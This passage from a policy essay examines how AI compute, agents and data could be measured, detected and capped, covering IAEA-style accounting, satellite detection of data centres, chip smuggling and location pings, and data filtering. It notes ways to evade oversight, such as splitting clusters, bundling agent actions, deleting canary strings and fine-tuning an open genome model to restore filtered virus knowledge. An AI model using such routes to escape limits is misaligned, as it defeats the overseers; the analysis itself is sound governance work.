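For example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100.

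Some of these exclusions are generous to developers. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* warns that learning by imitation, or distillation, can give a small model more ability per operation than ordinary training. The small model's total leaves out the compute used to train the model it imitates. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) would instead count all the compute a project uses. Developers would find it harder to shrink that total by relabelling part of the work, but counting safety tests would give them a reason to run fewer. Compute can be added up under either rule, but the overseer has to decide what to include.

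The estimate must be accurate to within 30 per cent, in the developer's best judgement, and the developer must document its assumptions. A company that reports 8 × 10^24 operations may therefore have used as few as 5.6 × 10^24 or as many as 1.04 × 10^25, and the higher figure is just over the threshold. This tolerance seems reasonable for a rule that triggers extra duties, especially as developers may have to make the estimate before training ends. A treaty that prohibits runs above a limit would need either a smaller margin or a limit low enough to allow for the error.

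### Effort and achievement

A count of operations measures how much work a computer did, not what the work achieved. According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, better algorithms and better data both reduce the number of operations an ability requires. If a new training method halved the operations needed for a given ability, meters would still count operations accurately, but a cap of 10^24 would permit a model that previously required 2 × 10^24. The overseer would have to halve the cap to keep the same ability out of reach.

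*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) likewise separates proof that a developer kept to a limit from evidence that the limit serves its purpose.

One response is to measure "effective compute", which *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests as a way to account for more efficient algorithms. Effective compute is roughly the number of operations an older algorithm would have needed to get the same result. That number depends on which older algorithm and which result the overseer chooses, and a new method may save many operations on mathematics but few on translation. Effective compute is closer to what the overseer cares about, but it is much less precise than a count of actual operations.

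Measuring ability directly does not provide a unit that adds up. Two copies of a model that each answer half the questions on a test correctly will mostly get the same half right, so their scores do not add up to full marks. An overseer can prohibit any single system that scores above a certain level, but a limit on the total ability of a thousand systems has no clear meaning.

### Why talent fails

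Research talent is an important resource with no adequate unit. Headcounts can be added, but they give ten new graduates the same weight as ten of the world's leading researchers. Unlike chips, researchers have no specifications for converting a count of one type into an equivalent count of another.

The h-index is a popular attempt to do better. A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each, but they do not have 21 papers with at least 21. Suppose two researchers who have never written a paper together each have an h-index of 20 and exactly 20 papers. If every paper has 20 citations, their combined list also has an h-index of 20, but if every paper has 40, the combined h-index is 40. The separate scores do not determine the combined one, so a cap on a laboratory's total h-index would be arbitrary.

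Adding up a team's scores on a test of research ability would be meaningful only if the scale had a true zero. Suppose one team has two members who score 100 and 90, and another has three who score 60 each. The first team leads by 190 to 180. Without a true zero, the test's designers could just as well add 50 points to every score, and then the second team would lead by 330 to 290.

Even a perfectly accurate score for each person would not be enough to work out what a team can do. Colleagues may achieve far more together than apart. A new member can also slow a project down, which breaks the condition that two amounts together are always more than either alone. Influence over people has no agreed unit either.

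### The EU's list of other measures

The AI Act does not rely on compute alone. As the law firm Paul, Weiss explains in *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*, the Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on the basis of other criteria. Annex XIII of the Act lists them, and they vary widely as measurements:

| Criterion in Annex XIII | Kind of measure | Does it add up? |
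|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Count | Yes, but two small models are not one large one |
| Size of the data set | Count of tokens | Only if the data do not overlap |
| Quality of the data set | No agreed unit | No |
| Compute used for training | Count of operations | Yes, under fixed counting rules |
| Types of input and output, such as text or images | Categories | No |
| Benchmarks, including adaptability, autonomy and access to tools | Mostly scores and ranks | No |
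| Number of business users and of registered end-users | Count | Only if nobody is counted twice |

Overlap matters because a second copy of a library doubles the number of tokens without adding any information. Parameters are easy to count but can be misleading. One model in the European Commission's examples has 600 million parameters and took 1.3 × 10^23 operations to train, while another has 3.8 billion parameters and took 7.5 × 10^22.

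The Commission can sensibly use every item on the list because it assesses one model at a time and doesn't need to add up figures across models. A cap on a country's total AI development could use far fewer of them, and training compute is the strongest candidate. The Commission's own work has also leaned towards compute. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note made a review of the compute threshold a priority for the year and postponed work on the systemic-risk criteria.

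### Counting what an agent does

Limiting training compute does little to constrain an agent that becomes more capable by reasoning for longer as it works. Osogami considers limiting inference compute but finds no clear unit to which the limit could apply. An agent can store the results of one run and use them in another, or pass them to a different agent, so it is hard to say where a run begins and ends.

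Osogami instead proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row without human intervention. Each permitted action should be harmless by itself, but nobody can be sure that a sequence of thousands is harmless. Regulators would allow sequences of T actions once there is enough evidence that all sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk of catastrophe. Osogami claims only that there are more dangerous sequences among the longer ones than among the shorter ones, not that a longer sequence is always more dangerous.

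Sequence length adds up, since 30 actions followed by 20 more make 50, but Osogami leaves open what counts as an action. One option is to count only steps that affect the outside world, such as a call to another program, and to ignore the tokens an agent produces while reasoning. A call that sends one message would then count the same as a call that starts a program to send 10,000. Developers would define both the permitted actions and the measure of length, subject to a regulator's review, so they could fit more steps into an agent's allowance by bundling many of them into one action.

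Groups of agents need a joint count. Osogami would map their actions as a connected graph and limit its size, which a central controller could do by tracking every agent. Osogami has no solution for agents that work together by chance. The proposal also gives each type of agent its own list of actions and its own limit. Fifty actions by a share-trading agent and fifty by a report-writing agent would have no common unit, so an overseer could not combine them into a single cap without first deciding how many reports are worth one trade.

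## Detectability: finding the resource when nobody declares it

Even with a perfect unit for compute, a regulator can add up only the chips it knows about. To cap the total, it also has to find undeclared chips. How well it can do so depends on its miss rate, which is the share of violations it overlooks, and its false alarm rate, which is the share of innocent cases it mistakes for violations.

An overseer can reduce either the miss rate or the false-alarm rate to zero by letting the other become very high. An inspector who suspects every building in a country will miss nothing but will raise a false alarm at every innocent one. Both rates also depend on the amount hidden and the time available to search. A full claim of detectability must therefore specify all four quantities. For example, an overseer might have a 90 per cent chance of finding an undeclared cluster of 10,000 chips within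 three months, while wrongly suspecting 1 per cent of innocent sites.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has for decades set detection goals in terms of amount, time and probability. Its "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture, and is 8 kg for plutonium. The time limits reflect how quickly a country could use the material. The agency estimates that a country with everything else ready could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days, but would need one to three months if the plutonium was still in spent reactor fuel. In 2001 the IAEA generally aimed to detect a diversion of separated plutonium within a month. It classed a 90 per cent chance of detection as high and a 20 per cent chance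 as low, and usually kept the false alarm rate to 5 per cent or less.

AI chips could leave an overseer even less time. Ten thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak rate would reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit in Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty, in about three days, and pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 in about a month. To prevent such a run, an overseer would probably have to find the cluster before it was switched on. Finding it later might not undo the damage. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that once a country has trained a dangerous model, it may have no way to prove to others that it has deleted every copy.

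### Declared and undeclared holdings

Checking a declaration is much easier than searching for something that nobody has declared. When a plant declares a list of similar items, IAEA inspectors check a random sample. The agency's formula for the size of the sample is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of items on the list, D is the number of missing or fake items the inspector wants to be able to catch, and β is the acceptable miss rate.

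The same formula would work for chips. Suppose a company declares 10,000 chips at one site, and the inspector accepts a 10 per cent chance of not detecting a shortfall. If 1,000 chips are missing, checking 23 at random is enough. If only 16 are missing, the inspector has to check 1,341. Sixteen is the number of H100s that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities. The formula assumes that the inspector always recognises a missing or fake chip.

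Sampling chips from the list cannot reveal chips that were never on it. For the same reason, the IAEA concludes that all nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful use only if it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in that country. For other countries, its conclusion covers only declared material. Hiroshima for Peace, a disarmament website, reported in the early 2020s that 72 countries had received the broader conclusion and 105 the narrower one.

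Of those 105 countries, 45 had no additional protocol in force. An additional protocol gives inspectors wider access, but the IAEA's head of safeguards conceded that it would not ensure they found every undeclared activity, according to *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005).

Baker and colleagues divide the problem for AI in the same way. An overseer has to verify that developers describe their declared uses of compute truthfully, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

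### Why a 1 per cent error can hide ten bombs' worth

Even declared material is hard to check if inspectors cannot count it. A reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel, handles much of it as liquid or powder, so the operator has to measure it. At the end of each period, the operator compares the amount that should be there with the amount that is:

MUF = PB + X − Y − PE

MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". PB is the stock at the beginning, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the stock at the end. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg. It should have 600 kg left. If the operator measures only 592 kg, the MUF is 8 kg, or one significant quantity.

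For items that inspectors can count, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other figure calls for an investigation. For liquids and powders, the IAEA expects some MUF because no measurement is exact. Its standard for a plutonium reprocessing plant is an error of 1 per cent, expressed as a standard deviation (the typical distance between the measured value and the true one). At a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. An error of that size could easily make the accounts show a loss when nothing is missing, or hide a real loss of 80 kg.

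How often would the inspector notice? IAEA tests traditionally assume that the errors follow a bell curve. To keep false alarms to 5 per cent, the inspector must then ignore any apparent loss below 1.645 standard deviations, which is about 132 kg. To keep them to 1 per cent, an example in the agency's 2022 glossary, the alarm level rises to about 186 kg. The chance of an alarm depends on the true loss as follows:

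| True loss in a year | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm if the false alarm rate is 5% | Chance of an alarm if the false alarm rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% | 1% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% | 1% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% | 9% |
| 263 kg | 33 | 95% | 83% |

Losing enough plutonium for a bomb hardly changes the chance of an alarm. Lyman gives a formula that the IAEA once used for the smallest loss its accounting could be expected to detect:

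E = 3.29 × δ × A

where δ is the relative error and A is the amount the plant handles between one physical inventory and the next. The factor of 3.29 is twice 1.645, because the loss has to be large enough to keep both false alarms and misses down to 5 per cent. For this plant, E is 263 kg. In 1990 Marvin Miller of MIT calculated 246 kg for Rokkasho, a Japanese plant of about the same size.

Monthly inventories would reduce A to 667 kg and E to about 22 kg, but E would still be nearly three significant quantities. To detect a loss of 8 kg with annual inventories, the operator would have to reduce the measurement error from 1 per cent to about 0.03 per cent.

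These figures are for accounting alone. The IAEA also uses seals and cameras, and its 1 per cent standard dates from the 1970s, so a modern plant may do better. But the Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project's *IAEA Cannot Safeguard Nuclear Facilities against Theft, Diversion of Bomb-Grade Material* (2014) concluded that the agency still could not confidently detect the removal of many bombs' worth of material in time.

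Lyman describes one such discrepancy at a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, where the MUF had grown to about 69 kg of plutonium by 1994. Much of it was probably powder stuck inside the equipment, but the instruments that measured this residue had an error of about 15 per cent, so the IAEA could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity. The operator spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment, and announced in 1996 that it had reduced the MUF to less than 10 kg.

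At the Thorp plant in Britain, a pipe leaked solution containing an estimated 190 kg of plutonium. The first sign came from the plant's material accounts, but only after eight months. European inspectors aimed to detect a loss of 8 kg within one month.

Lyman thinks inspectors should accept more false alarms in return for fewer misses, as people do at airports. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a false alarm at an airport delays a passenger by a few minutes, whereas the investigation at Tokai took years. The right balance depends on how easily an overseer can follow up a suspicion.

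Compute can be counted in chips or measured in operations. An inspector with access to a data centre can count the chips and expect no discrepancy, but an overseer has to estimate the operations, as with plutonium in solution. Ten thousand H100s running for a year at 40 per cent of their peak rate perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. An error of 1 per cent would be 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than the largest training run that Scher and colleagues would allow. The EU accepts an error of 30 per cent in developers' own estimates.

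Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that a data centre could instead account for so many of its chip-hours that too few remain for a violation. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours at the same speed, and the cluster has 87.6 million chip-hours in a year, so the overseer would have to verify more than 99 per cent of them.

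### Tracing chips to their owners

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, launched in April 2026, is the closest public equivalent to a world inventory of AI chips. It traces 15.7 million frontier AI chips to their owners, or 78 per cent of the world's 20.2 million.

Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. A separate Epoch project has identified data centres that house only 15 per cent of the 20.2 million chips, or about 3 million. The project covered only large sites that could be confirmed from public sources, so a broader search would find more.

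The figures for owners are also estimates, which Epoch AI derives from company disclosures, analysts' research and press reports. Nobody has checked them by counting chips. The figure for China leaves out smuggled chips, the ones an overseer would most want to find. Epoch AI also assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so the figures do not show who uses the chips.

Subtracting the traced chips from the total calculates material unaccounted for, and it has the same weakness as other calculations of that kind. A 1 per cent error in a total of 20.2 million is about 200,000 chips, enough for twenty clusters of 10,000. Estimates built from earnings reports probably have a larger error than that.

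Records could be much better for chips that factories have yet to make. Barnett thinks new chips are much easier to track than chips already sold are to find. Scher and Thiergart would rely more on tracking chips than on searching for secret data centres, partly because the supply chain is so narrow. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if an agreement tracked every new chip, overseers would need to search only for chips made before it began. That search would still be large, because more than 20 million frontier chips have already been sold.

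### Finding the buildings

Satellite images make it possible to look for data centres without the host country's consent. Koopmanschap and Barten report results from a program that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres in such images. It found every site in its sample with a power capacity above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. It missed all four sites below that level, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts.

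Four sites are too few to establish a miss rate. A program that could recognise half of all small data centres would still miss all four about 6 per cent of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They do not report the program's false alarm rate, which is also needed to judge it.

There is a physical reason to expect a drop at around this size, however. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is the most distinctive thing about a data centre from above. A 10-megawatt site typically needs an array of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, but the building itself may cover only about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent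 of larger ones, so the combination is unusual. Smaller data centres use the same cooling equipment as many other buildings:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Data centres worldwide at or above this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | No separate estimate |
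| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units, as on 43% of American commercial buildings | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The data centre counts come from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim. The range for the largest sites is a 70 per cent confidence interval and is probably too low, because the study lacked data on many company-owned and Chinese facilities.

Other methods have similar limits. Electricity records can reveal a large steady load, but smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also have one. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake other work for AI training. Smaller sites employ fewer people who might report a violation. Ground sensors can pick up vibration from cooling equipment, but someone must already suspect a site to put a sensor near it.

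The available methods also depend on who is looking. A foreign government can study satellite images without permission, but it needs access to a country's airspace to fly over a site and the utility's cooperation to read electricity records. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that overseers can find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody tries to hide them, but cannot rule out deliberately hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000.

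### Three hundred false alarms

Even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose an overseer screens 30,000 data centres, the top of the range for the number of sites above 0.1 megawatts, and ten of them contain an undeclared AI cluster. The test detects 90 per cent of these clusters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other sites. It finds nine and raises about 300 false alarms, so about one alarm in 34 is real.

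If the overseer screens only the 1,325 sites at the top of the range, looking for any above 10 megawatts, the same test gives 13 false alarms. If ten of those sites are in violation, nine of the 22 alarms are real. The test is equally accurate in both cases, but at the larger scale there are far fewer compliant sites to trigger false alarms.

The calculation for small sites is also too optimistic, because a hidden cluster may not be in a building listed as a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the United States alone has millions of mid-sized commercial electricity customers, many of which could account for a load of 0.1 megawatts. Screening one million of them at a 1 per cent false alarm rate would produce about 10,000 false alarms.

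A second test can remove many of these false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, the 300 false alarms would fall to three, and the overseer would still catch about eight of the ten clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten treat cooling equipment and power use as independent evidence for this reason. In practice some mistakes would overlap, since a cryptocurrency mine has both a large power supply and a lot of cooling. Inspectors could settle the remaining cases by visiting. A treaty body with rights of access might manage 300 visits a year, but 10,000 would be much harder, and a foreign government without those rights could make none.

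### Detectable at what scale?

Compute is easier to detect in large clusters than in small ones. Sastry and colleagues rated its detectability "High", and the argument from buildings and power use supports that rating for clusters of 100,000 chips. The argument is much weaker for clusters of 100 chips, which use a thousandth as much power and look like many other things.

According to Barnett, the vast majority of the world's AI compute is currently in relatively few large data centres. Barnett expects the number of chips elsewhere to grow unless governments intervene, and warns that wide dispersal might be effectively irreversible. The absolute number of untracked chips matters more than their share. If 1 per cent of chips remain untracked while the world's stock grows tenfold, the number of untracked chips also grows tenfold.

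Chips are harder to detect when they are spread across several sites, even if their total number stays the same. Suppose an overseer has a 90 per cent chance of finding a cluster of 10,000 chips, but only a 10 per cent chance of finding any given cluster of 1,000. If the 10,000 chips are split into ten small clusters, the overseer will find one cluster on average. It has a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one, which might be enough to expose the owner, but most of the chips would remain outside the cap. Barnett warns, as do Scher and Thiergart, that advances in distributed training, which uses several sites to train one model, would make small clusters more important to monitor.

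Better algorithms have a similar effect because they shrink the cluster that an overseer needs to find. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need 1,000 in about two years at the slower rate, or in about seven months at the faster one. Satellites can now recognise a site with 10,000 chips, but they probably could not recognise one with 1,000.

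A single agent runs on too few chips for an outside overseer to find it this way, but the developer that hosts it can compare the chip-hours available with those its records account for. A cluster of 1,000 chips has 168,000 chip-hours available each week. If the records account for 99 per cent of them, 1,680 are missing, almost 17 times the weekly allowance of 100 chip-hours in the earlier example. Unlike the operator of a plutonium plant, the developer can log each chip and each job separately, so it can aim for no discrepancy and investigate any that appears.

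## Excludability: keeping someone from a resource, with data as the hard case

An overseer that finds an undeclared cluster of chips still has to stop its owner from using it, so the chips must also be excludable. The term comes from economics, where excludability and rivalry are the two properties that determine how people can share a resource.

### Four kinds of good

Like computing power, a sandwich is rivalrous, but a radio broadcast isn't, since an extra listener takes nothing away from the others. Paul Samuelson built *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954) on this difference, contrasting private goods with goods that everyone consumes at once. Some goods fitted neither description. James Buchanan's *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965) dealt with goods such as swimming pools, which members share and outsiders cannot enter. Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation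 systems, where each user takes something from the rest but nobody can easily keep newcomers out. Economists now usually arrange the possibilities like this:

| | Rivalrous | Not rivalrous |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to exclude people | Private good: an AI chip | Club good: subscription television |
| Hard to exclude people | Common-pool resource: fish in the open sea | Public good: a published algorithm |

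A cap requires a way to exclude users. Rivalry is less essential, but it makes a cap easier to enforce. If a company owns 100 chips and gives one agent the use of 40, its other agents can use at most 60 at the same time. If it gives one agent a copy of a database, the other agents can still have all of it, so a cap on data depends entirely on controlling access.

### What it costs to keep people out

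Excludability depends on technology and law as well as on the resource. On the treeless plains of the American West, timber fences were too expensive for most ranchers, so cattle grazed wherever they could find grass. Joseph Glidden patented a practical barbed wire in 1874, and fencing soon became cheap enough to turn open pasture into private land. Similarly, anyone with an aerial could watch a television broadcast until companies learned to scramble the signal and sell decoders.

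Both inventions needed legal support. Ranchers who had lost access to grass and water cut the new fences, and Texas made fence-cutting a felony in 1884. Pay-television companies rely on laws against pirate decoders.

In *Toward a Theory of Property Rights* (1967), Harold Demsetz argued that people establish property rights when the gains exceed the costs. His main example is the Indigenous hunters of the Labrador Peninsula, who began dividing land into family hunting territories after the European fur trade made beavers more valuable. By the same reasoning, an overseer might accept a high cost to keep people from a very dangerous resource, but not from a mildly dangerous one.

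The person being kept out makes a similar calculation. A restriction that costs $1 million to get around will deter someone who wants $100,000 worth of computing, but probably not a company that wants $100 million worth.

### Refusing access and taking it back

An overseer can refuse access to a resource or take it back later. Refusal is often enough for a cap on a flow. Once an agent has used its 100 chip-hours for the week, the developer declines its next request. A cap on a stock also requires a way to take the resource back, because the holder may already have too much. If a country has 1 million chips and a treaty lowers its limit from 1 million to 800,000, blocking new sales would not remove the extra 200,000.

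Revoking compute is easy for whoever has the chips. A cloud company can end a customer's access in seconds. According to Sastry and colleagues, even hackers who break into a cluster are easy to expel once the owner notices them, and unusual energy or compute use could reveal them. But a regulator that has let a company buy chips may need a court order and police to seize them, and a foreign government may be able to take them only by force.

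Barnett recommends limits on selling chips directly to small buyers, who would be offered cloud access instead. This is mainly meant to keep chips in a few large data centres that governments can track, but it would also make access much easier to revoke.

However, revoking access to a resource cannot undo what a user has already done with it. A training run produces a model, which is data that the developer can copy, so the developer could still have the model after a regulator confiscated every chip used to train it.

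### Chips that got past the controls

American export controls are the largest test so far of excluding a country from AI chips. They work by blocking shipments, since the United States cannot take back a chip that has reached China.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. That would be roughly a third of China's AI compute and 3 per cent of the world's. The 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

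The estimate combines two approaches. The first counts chips that left legitimate supply chains. Indictments and press investigations allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted. Half of these come from one case, in which American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of hardware. The second approach multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each seems to handle. After adjustments, the first approach gives a median of about 530,000 and the second about 700,000.

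The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI assumes that the known cases account for between 10 and 80 per cent of all smuggling. If 200,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China, the total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and 2 million at 10 per cent. Some of the allegations may also be wrong. Bloomberg's reporting suggests that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia could find at its sites, but Epoch AI allows that none of them may have gone to China.

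CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Its researchers found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, although they called the data patchy. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Epoch AI based its model of the grey market on CNAS's model.

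Trade records provide further, separate evidence. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. A sixfold difference is hard to dismiss, even though countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons.

Whether the controls have worked depends on their purpose. They have made chips more expensive for Chinese buyers. In one case in Epoch AI's data, chips with a manufacturer's price of about $50 million resold for $103 million, and in another, $180 million worth resold for $230 million. A buyer who has to pay double can afford half as many chips, which helps if the aim is to slow a rival. A treaty that limits everyone's training runs would require much less smuggling. The smuggled chips would fill 66 clusters of 10,000 H100s, each of which could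 exceed Scher and colleagues' proposed limit within days.

Chinese companies can also use chips without importing them, by renting computing in other countries. The smuggling estimates exclude this rented computing, which Epoch AI described in April 2026 as generally permitted under American rules. Cloud companies could easily have cut off these customers, but the law didn't require it. The US Commerce Department has since issued new rules on remote access, and Nvidia announced in November that it would apply them worldwide (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

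### Making chips report their location

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make smuggled chips easier to find. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. It would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require exported AI chips to have a security mechanism that can reliably show whether anyone has diverted them. The options include on-site inspections, company declarations and "pings" that check a chip's location. Rehman objects that the text specifies only "periodic" inspections, which a dishonest owner could prepare for if the dates were predictable.

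A ping relies on the speed of light. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip replies using a secret key, and the server times the reply. If the round trip takes t seconds and c is the speed of light, the chip's distance d from the server can be no more than

d = c × t / 2

A reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds comes from within 1,500 kilometres of the server. By delaying a reply, the owner can only make the chip seem further away. To make it seem closer, a smuggler would have to extract the key and put it in a decoy near the server.

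The semiconductor industry's main American trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September report from Georgetown University's CSET, similarly concludes that a system of pings, with physical inspections to follow up leads, is feasible at a "non-trivial cost". It also warns that location checks have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

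These checks mostly improve detection. A ping from a chip in Shenzhen would show that somebody had smuggled it, but the chip would keep working. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip from the internet, leaving the missing reply as the only clue. Barnett would require new chips to prove their location before they could function. That would let an overseer revoke the use of a chip remotely, but the same mechanism could serve as the off switch that critics of compute governance fear.

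Congressional leaders want to pass the Chip Security Act and two related measures as part of the annual defence bill. China denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the related measures. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips overseas. The MATCH Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment.

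On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the package (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). None of the three bills had become law by then. The same day, his committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggling and the company's sales to Megaspeed (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Huang acknowledged that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, Faisal reports. A few days earlier, Nvidia had said it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its monitoring software.

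### Why data is harder to cap

Data has clear units, such as bytes and tokens, but the amount of data is a poor measure of its value. A coronavirus genome has about 30,000 letters, which fit into 7.5 kilobytes at two bits per letter. A cap of one gigabyte a day would stop an agent from downloading a high-definition film but let it copy every password in a large company.

Undeclared data is also hard to find. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so its owner may not notice. A drive that holds several terabytes fits in a pocket and needs hardly any power. Using data sometimes leaves a trace. Some researchers who write tests for AI models include a unique string of characters, called a canary, in their files. If a model can complete the string, it was probably trained on the test. This catches careless developers, but anyone who wants to hide the training can delete the string first.

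Data is excludable until somebody publishes or leaks it. After that, the owner can remove the original from a website but can't recall copies other people have downloaded. Sastry and colleagues call this the "copy problem". Copyright, contracts and criminal law discourage copying, but they work imperfectly, especially across borders.

Trained models have the same problem. Barnett puts the size of the largest open models at around one terabyte, which would take a little over two hours to send at one gigabit per second. Training spreads copies across many chips and saves intermediate versions, which is one reason deletion is hard to prove. If a developer has shared a model with only a few people, authorities might be able to stop it from spreading further, but they would find it extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made another copy.

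Copying also weakens caps on the flow of data to an agent. Suppose an agent may read 100 customer records a day from a database of 10,000. If it can save what it reads, it will have the whole database after 100 days. Ten such agents that divide the work and share their copies will need only ten days. An agent cannot save up compute this way, because unused chip-hours are lost.

### The attempt to restrict RSA

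The RSA algorithm shows how quickly control over information can disappear. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1977. It lets people exchange encrypted messages without first agreeing on a secret key. *Scientific American* described the method that August and offered a copy of the full memo to any reader who sent a stamped envelope.

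The same summer, an employee of the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence agency, warned an engineering society that publishing research on cryptography might break arms export laws. MIT held the memos back while it took legal advice, then mailed them. A journal published the paper in February 1978. After that, anyone could use the method, and no authority could withdraw it.

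The law did exclude some users later. MIT obtained an American patent on RSA in 1983, and until 2000 companies in the United States generally needed a licence to sell products that used it. In most other countries, the earlier publication had ruled out a patent. American export rules also restricted strong encryption products for years, but foreign programmers could write their own from the published paper. The restrictions therefore fell mainly on American companies that obeyed the law. Sastry and colleagues similarly worry that lawbreakers and foreign competitors may ignore restrictions on information in AI.

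RSA was especially hard to control because a programmer can write it in a few lines and another mathematician could have discovered it independently. Clifford Cocks, a British intelligence mathematician, had already done so in 1973. A large collection of laboratory measurements takes longer to copy, and someone without a copy would have to repeat the experiments.

### Keeping hazardous data out of models

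A developer can still withhold public data from its own model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing documents related to biological threats from the training data and training language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. The filtered models knew much less about the subject and showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on text about biological threats. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had typically failed within a few dozen steps. This is the strongest evidence that withholding data can limit what a model can do, even after its developer has published the model.

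But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone included it in the instructions. An agent with a search engine could look up what its model had never learned. Filtering the training data therefore limits such an agent only if the overseer also controls what the agent can read.

Anthropic researchers reported a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). Their best filter reduced a model's score on multiple-choice questions about weapons of mass destruction from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Random guessing would score 25 per cent, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing.

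Filtering has had less lasting success with models trained on genomes, because the developers of an open model can't stop people who download it from training it on the data they left out. The developers of Evo 2, an open model released in 2025, trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. In *Open-Weight Genome Language Model Safeguards* (2025), Black and colleagues trained the published model further on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans. This made the model better at predicting the sequences of human viruses it had not seen, and gave it a modest ability to identify coronavirus mutations that help the virus escape immunity.

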